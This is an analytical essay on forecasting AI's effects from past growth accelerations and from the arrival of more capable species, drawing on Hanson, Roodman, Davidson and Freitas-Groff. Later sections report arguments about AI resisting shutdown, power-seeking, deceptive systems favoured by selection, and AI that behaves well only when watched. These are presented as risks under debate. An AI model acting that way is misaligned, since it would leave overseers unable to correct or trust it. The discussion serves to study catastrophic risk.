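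Kishtainy replies that comparisons with the past may still hold even if AI learns to improve itself. The economist William Nordhaus devised tests for whether an economy is approaching unlimited growth and found that most were far from being met. Much of the economy is physical, and AI couldn't take it over completely until it could do jobs such as cutting hair and comforting crying toddlers. Such work could limit growth a great deal. If people had to do 30 percent of the work as slowly as before, and the rest of the economy couldn't grow without it, making everything else instantaneous would only multiply output by 3.3. That would still be far more than steam, electricity or computers achieved in a few decades.

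General-purpose technologies are a reasonable guide to AI's economic impact as long as AI helps with some tasks and people do the rest. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) accepts that such technologies usually change the economy gradually. But he argues that if AI replaces human labour in most areas, the closest comparisons are the Industrial Revolution and the beginning of farming.

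## Estimating economic impact from past changes in the growth rate

The world economy began to grow many times faster after people took up farming, and again after they industrialised. Forecasts that use these two changes as the reference class range from growth of 30 percent a year to an economy that doubles every two weeks. These are much more extreme than forecasts based on steam, electricity and computers. An economy doubles in 23 years at 3 percent annual growth and in under three years at 30 percent. If it doubled every two weeks, output would grow 67-million-fold in a year.

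### Hanson's growth modes

The two-week figure comes from the economist Robin Hanson. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) divides two million years of history into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. In his model, a faster mode starts as a small part of the old economy and keeps growing at its own pace until it dominates. He fitted the model to 54 estimates of world output.

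| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | About 16 |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 152-fold | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144-fold | More than 9.2 by 2000 |

The row for animal brains measures the size of the largest brains, not output, and Hanson includes it only as a rough comparison.

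If the next mode speeds up growth as much as farming did, its doubling time will be 6.3 years divided by 246, or about nine days. If it speeds up growth as much as industry did, this will be 6.3 years divided by 144, or sixteen days. In the final version of the paper, Hanson says the record only "weakly suggests" such a change within a century.

The two answers look close, but they rely on a doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has never reached. When Hanson wrote, it was doubling about every 15 years. His model explains the difference by treating the industrial revolution as a slow transition that is still under way, so growth should since have risen from about 5 percent a year towards 12 percent, but it hasn't. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports that world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. If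 a forecaster uses 19 years instead of 6.3, the industrial economy grew only 48 times faster than the farming economy, and the predicted next doubling time is between one and five months.

Hanson also fitted a simpler model that adds up four growth modes, and it matches the data almost as well. It splits the industrial era into two modes, one in which the economy doubles every 58 years and another in which it doubles every 15. With this split, past speed-ups include much smaller ones, and the next doubling time could be anywhere from 18 days to four years.

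Hanson dates the next change by assuming that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. Foraging lasted for 8.9 and farming for 7.6, but output had doubled more than 9.2 times in the industrial era by 2000. By this count, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If the industrial era lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of brains did, the date is 2072. Hanson also tries counting only from 2020, when industry overtakes farming in his model. Then 7.6 doublings of 6.3 years each would take 48 years and end in 2067. At the actual pace of 19 years per doubling, they would take until about 2164.

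Hanson tested the model by fitting it to data up to 1900. It still put industry's doubling time at 6.4 years, but it had industry overtaking farming in about 2060 instead of 2020. It also predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, but output grew 37-fold. He concludes that the timing estimates are less reliable than the growth rates.

In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson uses the observed doubling time of 15 years and estimates that past changes sped up growth by factors of about 250 and 60. He expects a doubling time of a week to a month after the next change, although dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months.

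Hanson argues that improving one industry wouldn't be enough to cause such a change, since farming, transport and energy each make up a small share of a rich economy. But about two thirds of income goes to wages, so he suggests that a machine that can replace human labour in general could cause it. He thought the best chance of getting one within a century was to copy human brains in software, but his economic argument applies to any machine that can do most mental work.

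### One long acceleration

Other researchers see a single acceleration instead of separate modes. The post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0, based on estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long. The first eight doublings took 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, and the ninth, which ended in 1995, took 20.

In a well-known 1993 paper, Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the acceleration. A population twice as large has twice as many inventors, and everyone can use what they invent. For most of history, better technology made populations larger instead of richer, because they grew until incomes fell back to near subsistence. More people then produced more ideas, which supported still more people. In this model, the growth rate rises in proportion to population.

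Roodman, who worked at Open Philanthropy, uses a more general formula. If y is world output, its growth rate is

s × y^B

where s is a constant. When B is 0, growth is steady. When B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, as it is to population in Kremer's model. Roodman estimates B at 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BC. Each time output doubles, the growth rate therefore rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, and the next doubling takes only 68 percent as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the following ones take 13.7 years, 9.3 years and so on. Infinitely many of these doublings fit into 63 years, so the formula predicts infinite output on a definite date. If output is now growing at a rate g, the time left is

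1 / (B × g)

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made the same kind of projection for world population and arrived at Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed to about 1 percent a year.

Roodman's full model includes random shocks that could in principle prevent the explosion, but the probability that they do is about 10^−69. The median date for the explosion is 2047. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, which would violate the laws of physics. He thinks the result may mean that output will grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that it will collapse because growth destroys something the economy depends on.

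The formula above shows that 2047 is probably too early even under the model's own assumptions. Without the random shocks, an explosion in 2047 requires output to have been growing at 6.5 percent a year in 2019. Output had actually grown by an average of about 3.7 percent a year since 2000. Starting from that rate moves the explosion to about 2069. Roodman's model starts from the level of output in 2019, so it treats the recent slow growth as the result of random shocks that shouldn't continue.

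In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asks the more modest question of whether world output could grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100. In Roodman's data, growth first passed 0.03 percent a year in 5000 BC, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the intervals had kept shrinking in the same proportion, the third would have taken about 40 years, and growth would have reached 30 percent in the 1940s. The trend is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for expecting 30 percent growth within decades.

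### Why growth stopped accelerating

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, with no sign of acceleration. Davidson attributes this to a break in the feedback loop that Kremer described. Until the late nineteenth century, more ideas raised output, more output supported a larger population, and a larger population produced more ideas. From about 1880, people in the leading economies had fewer children as they got richer. American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. Extra output no longer produced extra inventors, so growth stopped accelerating. It stayed steady because the number of researchers kept rising while new ideas became harder to find.

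AI could restore the feedback if it can do the work of researchers and other workers. More output would then pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and more output. In their review of economic models, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, because machines could build more machines. Automating only research might not have the same effect.

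If Davidson is right about the cause, a curve fitted to ten thousand years of history no longer describes the present economy, and there is little reason to believe the date it predicts. The history would instead support a conditional forecast that growth could accelerate again if AI replaces people in both production and research. Forecasters would need evidence other than growth data to estimate when AI will be able to do that. Davidson also considers stagnation plausible. If populations stop growing and AI doesn't replace researchers, the number of researchers will rise more slowly and growth should slow.

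Economists mostly expect the steady trend to continue. Every expert in a survey that Davidson cites thought it 90 percent likely that average annual growth in output per person would stay below 5 percent until 2100. But the survey included growth rates only for 1900 to 2000, and left out the earlier acceleration and AI. Their answers therefore roughly match a forecast that uses the twentieth century as the reference class.

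### A tiny sample and poor data

Hanson's record contains only two changes of growth mode, or three if the start of foraging counts. That is too few to predict the size of the next change, but enough for a crude estimate of how often changes happen. World output has doubled about 27 times since foraging began, including roughly 11 doublings in the industrial era so far, which gives one change per 13.5 doublings. If a doubling now takes 20 years and a change is equally likely in each, the chance of a new growth mode is about 4 percent in the next ten years and 25 percent by 2100. This calculation uses no information about AI. It suggests that a large change in growth this century isn't far-fetched, but it doesn't support the idea that a change is overdue.

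The data for most of this history are also poor. De Long had almost no direct measurements of early output, so he calculated it from population estimates. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) found that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. It also found almost no evidence in newer archaeological data that the industrial revolution continued a long acceleration. A one-off change fits the data at least as well, so the well-documented part of the reference class might have only one member.

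Using several datasets doesn't solve this problem. Kremer, De Long and Hanson all rely on the same 1978 population atlas for much of the period since 10,000 BC. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) explains that Angus Maddison's widely used series also draws heavily on this atlas for the years before 1500. Models that fit all of these series well may therefore be fitting the same guesses.

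In a comment, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted Garfinkel's criticism of the data but not his conclusion. He pointed out that growth clearly accelerated over several centuries after 1500, when the data are better, and that a model with three steady modes fits this period badly. Continuous acceleration also needs fewer assumptions. Christiano conceded that continuous acceleration makes the slow growth of recent decades surprising, and that a model with separate modes fits the slowdown somewhat better.

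Roodman replied on Garfinkel's post that rejecting Kremer's exact formula doesn't rule out an explosion. Kremer's version requires B to be 1, but output still becomes infinite in finite time for any B above 0. He agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes and that those episodes may all be in the past. His own model supports this to some extent, because when he fitted it to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10 percent chance of output as high as it was in 1820.

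Garfinkel's criticism therefore weakens the precise forecasts more than the general case that growth could speed up. The forecast dates and doubling times depend on unknown details of ancient history. But nobody disputes that growth increased greatly around the industrial revolution, and Davidson argues that we can give some probability to a further increase without understanding why that one happened.

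### Tasks that resist automation

The most important current debate is whether work that AI can't do would prevent explosive growth. Such work would take up a growing share of total spending as everything else got cheaper, which economists call the Baumol effect.

Suppose half of all spending goes to tasks done by machines, whose output grows by 20 percent a year, and half to tasks done by people, whose output grows by 1 percent. If the two kinds of work are poor substitutes for each other, the economy grows by almost 10 percent in the first year. But as machine work gets cheaper, its share of total spending shrinks, and growth slows to about 3.5 percent a year after ten years and 1.5 percent after twenty. (These figures assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.5; a value below 1 means the tasks depend on each other.) Growth stays high only if machines keep taking over tasks that people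 still do.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the slow tasks weak links. Desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but their users aren't 100 million times as productive, partly because somebody still has to decide what to calculate. Jones thinks AI could well accelerate growth eventually, but only after it has taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

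Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) uses American data to estimate how much automation has contributed to growth. It finds that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so the economy gains whenever a task passes from people to machines. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) reports that, on Jones and Tonetti's estimates, automation accounts for about half of past growth.

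Their simulations of the future vary widely. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites a result in which output is only 4 percent higher by 2040, or about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, which extends the rapid progress of computer chips to the whole economy, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner.

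Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) get a very different result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, progress in one area of research helps others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5 percent of tasks in other sectors, growth becomes explosive within six years. Weak links don't prevent this in the model as long as automation spreads fast enough.

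*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) suggests why automation might keep spreading. In its model, AI learns to do a task from data, and using machines for that task produces more data. When tasks depend on each other, companies invest more in machines for the tasks with the least data, because those tasks limit overall output. Those tasks then become the next ones to automate, and in the long run automation outweighs the Baumol effect.

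This mechanism works only if data and investment are enough to automate the remaining tasks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers the possibility that they aren't, particularly for physical work. If even one essential physical task can't be automated with any amount of computing power, the economy still needs human labour. If computing power is limited, tasks that take a great deal of it to automate can have the same effect.

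AI research could have weak links too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between making AI more capable, so it can do more research tasks, and making it cheaper to run, so a company can use more copies. Cheaper AI plays the same role as population growth in Kremer's explanation, and without it the number of automated researchers stays fixed and progress can't keep accelerating. The tasks that only people can do limit progress if AI doesn't also become more capable.

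All of these models allow slow tasks to hold back growth, so the main disagreement is about how quickly AI will take them over. Jones and Tonetti base their estimates on decades of American automation, so their slower forecasts have much in common with those based on general-purpose technologies. Davidson and his colleagues use recent trends in AI progress, which come largely from software. Neither kind of evidence is much help in predicting how soon AI could run a construction site or judge which research questions are worth asking. The simulations show what follows from fast or slow automation, but they can't establish which is more likely.

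### What would show up in growth data

To raise world growth from 3 to 30 percent a year, AI would have to add 27 percentage points. That is about fifteen times what computers contributed to US growth in their best years and nearly four hundred times Acemoglu's estimate for AI. Even a much smaller effect would be hard to explain as ordinary technological diffusion. If growth in US output per person rose from 2 to 6 percent and stayed there for several years, AI would be contributing more than steam, electricity or computers ever did. The same growth in a poorer country would be weaker evidence of AI's effect, since it could come from adopting technology that richer countries already have.

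The share of income that goes to workers would help identify the cause. Trammell and Korinek expect full automation to raise growth and reduce this share at the same time. The share could also fall because companies gained more power over wages, for example, but that wouldn't normally make the economy grow much faster.

A forecaster could get an earlier indication from the parts of the economy that AI has already automated. A sector that makes up 0.3 percent of the economy and doubles every year adds only 0.3 percentage points to growth. If it kept doubling, it would pass 10 percent of the economy after about five years and then add 10 points a year. But Hanson points out that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down as they become limited by the size of the economy. Rapid growth in AI revenue is therefore consistent with both reference classes while the industry is small. The evidence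 for a new growth mode would be much stronger if AI companies kept up that pace after reaching several percent of the economy and the production of chips, electricity and robots grew nearly as fast.

Economy-wide growth may give very little warning before it accelerates. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that the shift to an economy that doubles every month or faster will take less than five years. Until that shift begins, his model implies the same ordinary growth as a forecast based on electricity or computers, so slow growth today is only weak evidence against his model.

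## Estimating catastrophe from the arrival of more capable species

The arrival of humans among the other animals is the most common comparison for judging whether people would survive a much faster economy or keep control of it, which growth figures can't show. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He argues that our fate could similarly depend on machines if they surpass us in general intelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019).

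Gorillas are stronger than people, and Campanella (2024) notes that the two share almost 98 percent of their genes. In the Oxford Martin School's summary of Bostrom's argument, humans had slightly better brains and compounded that advantage over millennia by making tools.

The argument shows that one species can come to depend on another, but it doesn't establish what then happens to the dependent species. Gorillas are endangered but still exist. To get a base rate, a forecaster has to count how many species died out after a more capable one arrived and measure how much the survivors lost.

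### From gorillas to a base rate

Freitas-Groff tries to estimate the risk of catastrophe from the arrival of more capable species. He thinks the record of species is relevant because most arguments about AI risk are about intelligence in general. For example, the instrumental convergence argument holds that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. If so, intelligent animals should behave that way too, and their history is a test of the claim.

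His main example is the loss of the megafauna, large land animals such as mammoths and giant ground sloths. About 50 percent of megafauna species died out between roughly 38,000 and 2,000 BC, after humans arrived. This suggests a 50 percent chance of human extinction if AI affects us as humans affected these animals.

But humans are only one intelligent species. There are eight living species of great ape, including humans, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. The average great ape species eliminated 50/8, or 6.25 percent, of megafauna species. Across all 450 or so primate species, the average is 0.11 percent. He repeats the calculation for other losses, and for genera (groups of closely related species), using the four genera of great apes and the 72 genera of primates.

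| Losses counted | Humans alone | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 17% | 0.93% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species, projected over the next 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

The estimate varies by a factor of about four depending on which losses are counted, and by a factor of up to 450 depending on the divisor, although the number of monkey species has no obvious bearing on what AI will do.

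Dividing by eight amounts to assuming a one in eight chance that AI will affect us as humans affected the megafauna, and a seven in eight chance that it will be as harmless as an orangutan. A forecaster could skip the apes and estimate that chance directly:

chance of extinction = chance that AI resembles humans in this respect × 50 percent

Setting the first number at one half gives 25 percent. The record of species can provide only the second number.

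Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a good reason to count the other apes as cases. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled what happened to mice, so greater intelligence isn't enough to give one species power over another. Carlsmith adds that people's control over other species has limits, and that intelligence may not best explain that control, since an uneducated human alone in the wild would often do worse than a chimpanzee.

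On the other hand, AGI in Davidson's sense would have the abilities that separate humans from chimpanzees. It could plan, use language, build on what others had learned, and invent new technology. It would also start with everything people have written down. That makes it much more like a human than like an average ape, so dividing by 450 looks hard to defend. Dividing by a small number could still make sense to reflect doubt about whether AI will pursue its own goals.

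### Evidence from invasive mammals

Freitas-Groff also looks at mammals that people have introduced to islands. A rat brings abilities that an island's birds have never faced, even though it isn't obviously more intelligent than every bird it meets. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the same comparison, warning that AIs could become "like an invasive species" and outcompete humans.

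The extinction rates are low. In a 2004 study of island birds by Tim Blackburn and colleagues, each additional species of introduced predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. Introduced herbivores had no effect. Freitas-Groff estimates from other data that the average invasive mammal will eventually eliminate about 0.3 percent of species.

This class has a practical advantage over the great ape class because it contains many separate arrivals. The megafauna record involves one arriving species, humans, whose effects scientists can observe on several continents. But most invasive mammals can't change their methods when they run out of easy prey, so the class is informative about a sudden new capability but much less so about an opponent that plans.

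### Converting millennia into decades

The megafauna disappeared over about 36,000 years. If the losses had been spread evenly, about 0.07 percent of the species would have died out in any fifty-year period. Freitas-Groff estimates the risk in the first ten and fifty years after superhuman AI appears, so he has to decide how much faster AI would act than humans did.

He uses two clocks. On the biological clock, AI causes extinctions no faster than humans did, and he rounds the human-based rates down to zero. The computing clock measures time by how much thinking a species has done. He uses Cotra's estimate of the brain's computing power to add up the computation of all the people who lived before the megafauna died out, then uses her forecasts to estimate how soon AI could match that total. He gets about a 25 percent chance within ten years of superhuman AI's arrival and treats it as certain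 within fifty.

The computing clock probably runs too fast. Prehistoric people used most of their brains' computation to see, walk and talk, and they could spread across the world only as fast as they could travel and have children. Running the same amount of computation in a data centre wouldn't by itself move anything in the physical world. The biological clock is probably too slow, since AI could use factories, weapons and communications that prehistoric people never had. The truth should lie between the two, but that range covers almost everything from zero to the full rate.

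Freitas-Groff's estimates for extinction over fifty years range from 0 to 67 percent. The highest comes from treating AI as equivalent to humans, counting genera, and using the computing clock. The weighted arithmetic mean is 6.7 percent in his summary but 8.2 percent in the body. The averages with no time limit also differ, at 8.9 and 11 percent, so the discrepancy probably comes from the weights or the list of measures, not the time adjustment. Using a geometric mean, which gives large values less influence, changes the result more, to 0.5 percent in the summary and 0.9 percent in the body.

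### Why control comes out likelier than extinction

Freitas-Groff's second measure is the share of resources that a newly capable species takes. Humans use about half of the world's land, or 15 percent of the Earth's surface. If the growth in land use continued, they would eventually use 100 percent of the land. Humans and their domesticated animals make up 4 percent of animal biomass but only 0.016 percent of all biomass. The highest of these figures is more than 6,000 times the lowest, even before he divides by the number of apes or primates. His average is 12 percent with no time limit and 6 percent over fifty years.

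He also measures the share held by governments and corporations. American government spending equals about 44 percent of GDP, governments employ 18 percent of workers in rich countries, and corporations hold more than half of the world's assets. Almost everyone is a citizen of some state, which he counts as 99.9 percent control. The average is 40 percent. Over fifty years it falls to 20 percent, because he gives half the weight to a biological timescale, on which nothing would happen in that period.

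These percentages measure very different kinds of control. A government that spends 44 percent of GDP returns much of it as pensions and schools, and a state doesn't control its citizens as a farmer controls cattle. People also own the corporations and vote for many of the governments. Freitas-Groff considers this class less informative than the species, mainly because an organisation's resources are hard to separate from its members'.

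He considered two possible measures of extinction for this class. About 90 percent of minority languages may disappear, and nearly everyone in the United States was self-employed before the industrial revolution, compared with about 10 percent now. He left extinction out because he decided that both changes mostly reflect absorption into larger groups rather than dying out.

In his combined results, AI's expected share of resources is well above the chance of human extinction, which makes sense because a powerful species can take a great deal from another without driving it extinct. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used the genomes of 139 surviving species to reconstruct their past numbers. It found declines in 91 percent of them, and estimates that the total number and mass of megafauna fell by 92 to 95 percent over 50,000 years. An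 extinction rate does not reflect the declines in these 139 species, because they all survived.

Most of the gap between resources and extinction in the combined results comes from classes other than species, such as organisations, which have high shares of resources, and known threats like asteroids, which have very low extinction rates. Over fifty years, the species average is 6 percent for resources, slightly below the 6.7 percent for extinction. With no time limit, the average is higher for resources, at 12 percent compared with 8.9 percent for extinction. The order seems to reverse because Freitas-Groff weighted the clocks differently for the two outcomes. His fifty-year average is half the unlimited one for resources but three quarters of it for extinction. With equal weights, the fifty-year extinction figure would fall to about 4.5 percent.

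The two numbers also measure different things. A 20 percent share of resources could mean that AI is certain to control a fifth of everything, or that it has a one in five chance of controlling everything. On most views, only AI controlling everything would be a catastrophe. Freitas-Groff adds, in reply to comments on his post, that people would keep their autonomy if they decided what AI did with the resources. His rough guess is that AI will erode human autonomy over about 10 percent of our future.

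### Whether humans killed the megafauna

The 50 percent figure depends on the assumption that humans caused the extinctions. Many of them happened while the last ice age was ending, and scientists have long debated how much the climate contributed.

The most thorough recent review, *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024), attributes the extinctions to humans. It reports that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating mammals weighing a tonne or more survived, while smaller animals and plants suffered few losses. Nothing similar had happened for at least 30 million years, despite many changes in climate, and the extinctions came at very different times in different regions. All of this fits the spread of human hunters better than climate change. Genetic evidence also shows that populations of the surviving species fell on every landmass between 76,000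 and 32,000 years ago, which human expansion explains better than climate.

Other researchers are less sure. *Destructive by nature?* notes that archaeologists have found few sites with both human artefacts and megafauna remains, and that two recent models gave opposite results. The model that attributes the extinctions to humans is by Lemoine, who also worked on the review. According to *Expanding the Zooarchaeology by Mass Spectrometry reference library for North American mammals*, scientists still fiercely debate the causes of the extinctions in North America, which lost about 38 genera of mammals. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* calls the South American evidence inconclusive.

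The case for humans as the main cause looks strong, but the forecast depends on it much less than on the divisor. If humans caused only half of the losses, the 50 percent would become 25 percent, and the average for great apes would become 3.1 percent.

How the megafauna died matters more. Hunters could wipe out large animals because they offered plenty of meat and bred slowly. Svenning and colleagues found very few extinctions among mammals weighing between 1 and 9 kilograms. Freitas-Groff replies to this kind of objection that hunting is just one way for a species to expand without regard for its neighbours, and that AI could do the same in other ways. That is a fair reason to include the megafauna, but it doesn't justify using their extinction rate, because AI wouldn't hunt people for food. If the danger is that AI would take over land and energy, the projected losses among today's mammals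 (16 percent) are a closer comparison than the megafauna's 50 percent.

The rates may also be too low. Humans need the same air and water as other animals, which limits how far we can change the planet without harming ourselves, but machines don't share that need. A commenter on Freitas-Groff's post suggests that a superintelligent AI might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop its equipment corroding. No mammal has done anything comparable, but Freitas-Groff mentions that cyanobacteria, microbes that produce oxygen, may have set off an ice age that covered the whole planet. He leaves them out of his calculation because he restricts it to animals.

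### Neanderthals

Neanderthals may be a better comparison than mammoths. They made tools, hunted in groups and lived much as modern humans did, so the two competed for the same food and territory. People and AI might compete for more of the same things than people and elephants do.

Freitas-Groff considered making a separate estimate for the genus *Homo* but decided against it. Of its roughly 18 species, he thought modern humans might have driven only Neanderthals, and possibly the small *Homo floresiensis* of Indonesia, to extinction. One in 18 is 5.6 percent, close to his average for species in general. But most of those 18 species were gone before modern humans spread out of Africa, so modern humans couldn't have caused their extinction. Only a handful remained, and none survives today. If there were five, attributing one extinction to modern humans gives a rate of 20 percent, and attributing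 all five gives 100 percent.

It is still unclear why Neanderthals disappeared. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* sorts the explanations into population size, environment, competition and interbreeding, and they can all be partly true. Its model shows how repeated small migrations of modern humans could have absorbed the Neanderthals. Absorption has no obvious equivalent with AI, and Freitas-Groff doesn't count it as extinction.

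Neanderthals may already have been vulnerable when modern humans arrived. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* finds that their range had shrunk and expanded again, probably because of the climate. The last Neanderthals across Europe came largely from a single population that began to diversify in southwestern France about 65,000 years ago, which left them genetically very similar. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* argues that competition from modern humans could have kept scattered groups out of the best territory, even without violence. Researchers have not found good evidence that Neanderthals and modern humans fought each other directly.

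Neanderthals are an example of how a species could disappear without anyone trying to eliminate it. But they don't give us a usable rate of catastrophe, because the estimate ranges from 5.6 to 100 percent depending on which species are counted and who is held responsible for the extinctions.

Including extinct relatives would also change the calculation for great apes. Freitas-Groff counts only living species, to avoid including short-lived ones, but this leaves out the relatives most likely to have done harm. *On the ecological impact of prehistoric hunter-gatherers in Europe* describes evidence that Neanderthals hunted straight-tusked elephants, the largest land mammals of their time. Svenning and colleagues report signs that human relatives began driving megafauna to extinction before modern humans did. If so, modern humans are not the only member of the class that caused extinctions.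 But a full list would also include many extinct apes that did no known damage, so the average could move either way.

### Domesticated animals

Some species became more numerous after humans took control of them. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, is extinct, but cattle number more than a billion. A reference class of domesticated animals would have a very low extinction rate and almost complete loss of control, since farmers decide where the animals live, whether they breed and when they die.

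Working animals stay numerous only as long as they are useful. Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* describes Bostrom's example of the horse. Carriages and ploughs at first made horses more productive. Then cars and tractors replaced horses, and their number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s. Unlike horses, people can own property and vote, so losing their jobs wouldn't have the same consequences as long as they kept those rights.

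Svenning and colleagues report that Europe's grey wolf population has grown more than eighteenfold since the 1960s, largely because people became more tolerant of wolves. The wolves hadn't become better at resisting humans. This supports Bostrom's original point about gorillas, since even the wolves' recovery depended on what humans wanted. It also suggests that the goals of the more capable species matter as much as its abilities.

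### Whether it matters that humans design AI

Carlsmith thinks the most important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while humans will control much of the process that produces AI. He acknowledges that whether this control will be good enough is a separate question. Freitas-Groff says his estimates could be too high because humans design AI, but he leans towards thinking they are too low, because an AI might improve itself far beyond human intelligence.

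Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that AI poses almost none of this danger because it is designed rather than evolved. Animals want to survive and compete because natural selection eliminated those that didn't. Language models didn't go through that process. They produce answers for other people's purposes and, in his view, have no drive to dominate anyone. If he is right, we can't infer anything about AI from what happened when more capable species arrived.

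One reply is that AI could still go through natural selection. Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection acts on anything that varies and competes, and that companies and armies under pressure will keep the AI systems that benefit them most, including ones that deceive people or seek power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* acknowledges that people would begin by choosing cooperative systems, but predicts that people will lose control of the selection once AIs deal mainly with one another.

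Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, answer that AI development looks more like domestication than evolution in the wild. Breeders selected dogs and cattle for docility, and AI companies can likewise choose systems that are obedient and harmless. Even fierce competition between companies wouldn't necessarily favour selfish AI, because customers want products that do what they are told. This argument seems right for behaviour customers can see, but it is less reassuring about an AI that behaves well only when someone is checking, since selection would then favour the appearance of obedience.

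The other reply is instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on evolution. Russell's version is that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", so even a machine with a harmless goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry objects that this relies on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation go together, whereas natural selection has a proven record of producing selfish creatures. Heylighen also rejects it, arguing that no real system could calculate the consequences of its actions well enough to maximise a single goal. But a system doesn't have to maximise anything perfectly to work out that being switched off would stop it from finishing a task.

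The record can't settle this dispute, because it contains no species that designed a more capable successor. Gorillas didn't design humans, and the dogs and cattle that people bred can't outplan their breeders. Corporations come closest, since people create them and they can do far more than any individual. They have acquired enormous resources without wiping anyone out. But Carlsmith points out that they still depend on human abilities and values in ways that a fully automated company would not. Employees can refuse an order or report a crime, and a company that needed no employees would lack that restraint.

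## Estimating catastrophe from feared inventions and failed doomsday claims

Humans have survived many inventions that looked dangerous, as well as asteroids and pandemics, and a long series of predictions that the world was about to end have failed. None of these records contains a human extinction, yet Freitas-Groff derives an extinction risk of 5 percent from the record of feared inventions and 0.005 percent from the record of hazards such as asteroids. Sceptics often cite the failed predictions too, usually without deriving a number from them.

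### Inventions that looked dangerous

Freitas-Groff went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story about how they might cause something like extinction. He then grouped them into distinct categories. For the risk over fifty years he has nine categories and no extinctions, so the Jeffreys prior gives

1 / (2 + 2 × 9) = 1/20, or 5 percent

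If he counts the inventions separately, the total is about 80 and the estimate drops to 0.6 percent. He also estimated the share of today's emerging technologies that come with a plausible claim of extinction risk and applied that share to the past, which leaves about seven feared inventions and gives an estimate of 6.3 percent.

His figures for the first ten years are slightly lower, at 4.5 percent by category and 0.5 percent by invention. They are lower only because they use a longer list, with ten categories and about 90 inventions. The list is presumably longer because some entries are too recent to have a fifty-year record.

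The grouping is a matter of judgement. A forecaster could count gunpowder, dynamite and TNT as three inventions or as one category, explosives. The two estimates differ mostly because one is a risk per category and the other a risk per invention. Eighty inventions in nine categories is about nine per category. By the same rule, the chance that at least one of the next nine inventions causes extinction is about 5 percent, which matches the estimate by category. The lower figure therefore applies only if AI is a single invention. AI looks more like a category, since many companies keep releasing new systems and each system could bring its own risk. When Freitas-Groff used data on AI incidents, treating every company, patent or publication as a separate source of risk raised his extinction estimate by one or two orders of magnitude.

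No invention on the list caused an extinction, so the estimate also depends on the half an extinction that the Jeffreys prior adds. Adding a twentieth of an extinction instead, with the same total weight, would lower the estimate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, so the choice of prior can matter as much as the length of the list. The Jeffreys prior starts from an even chance that a feared invention ends humanity, and it doesn't account for the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have already survived. Freitas-Groff therefore suggests treating the result as an upper limit on what a reference class can support.

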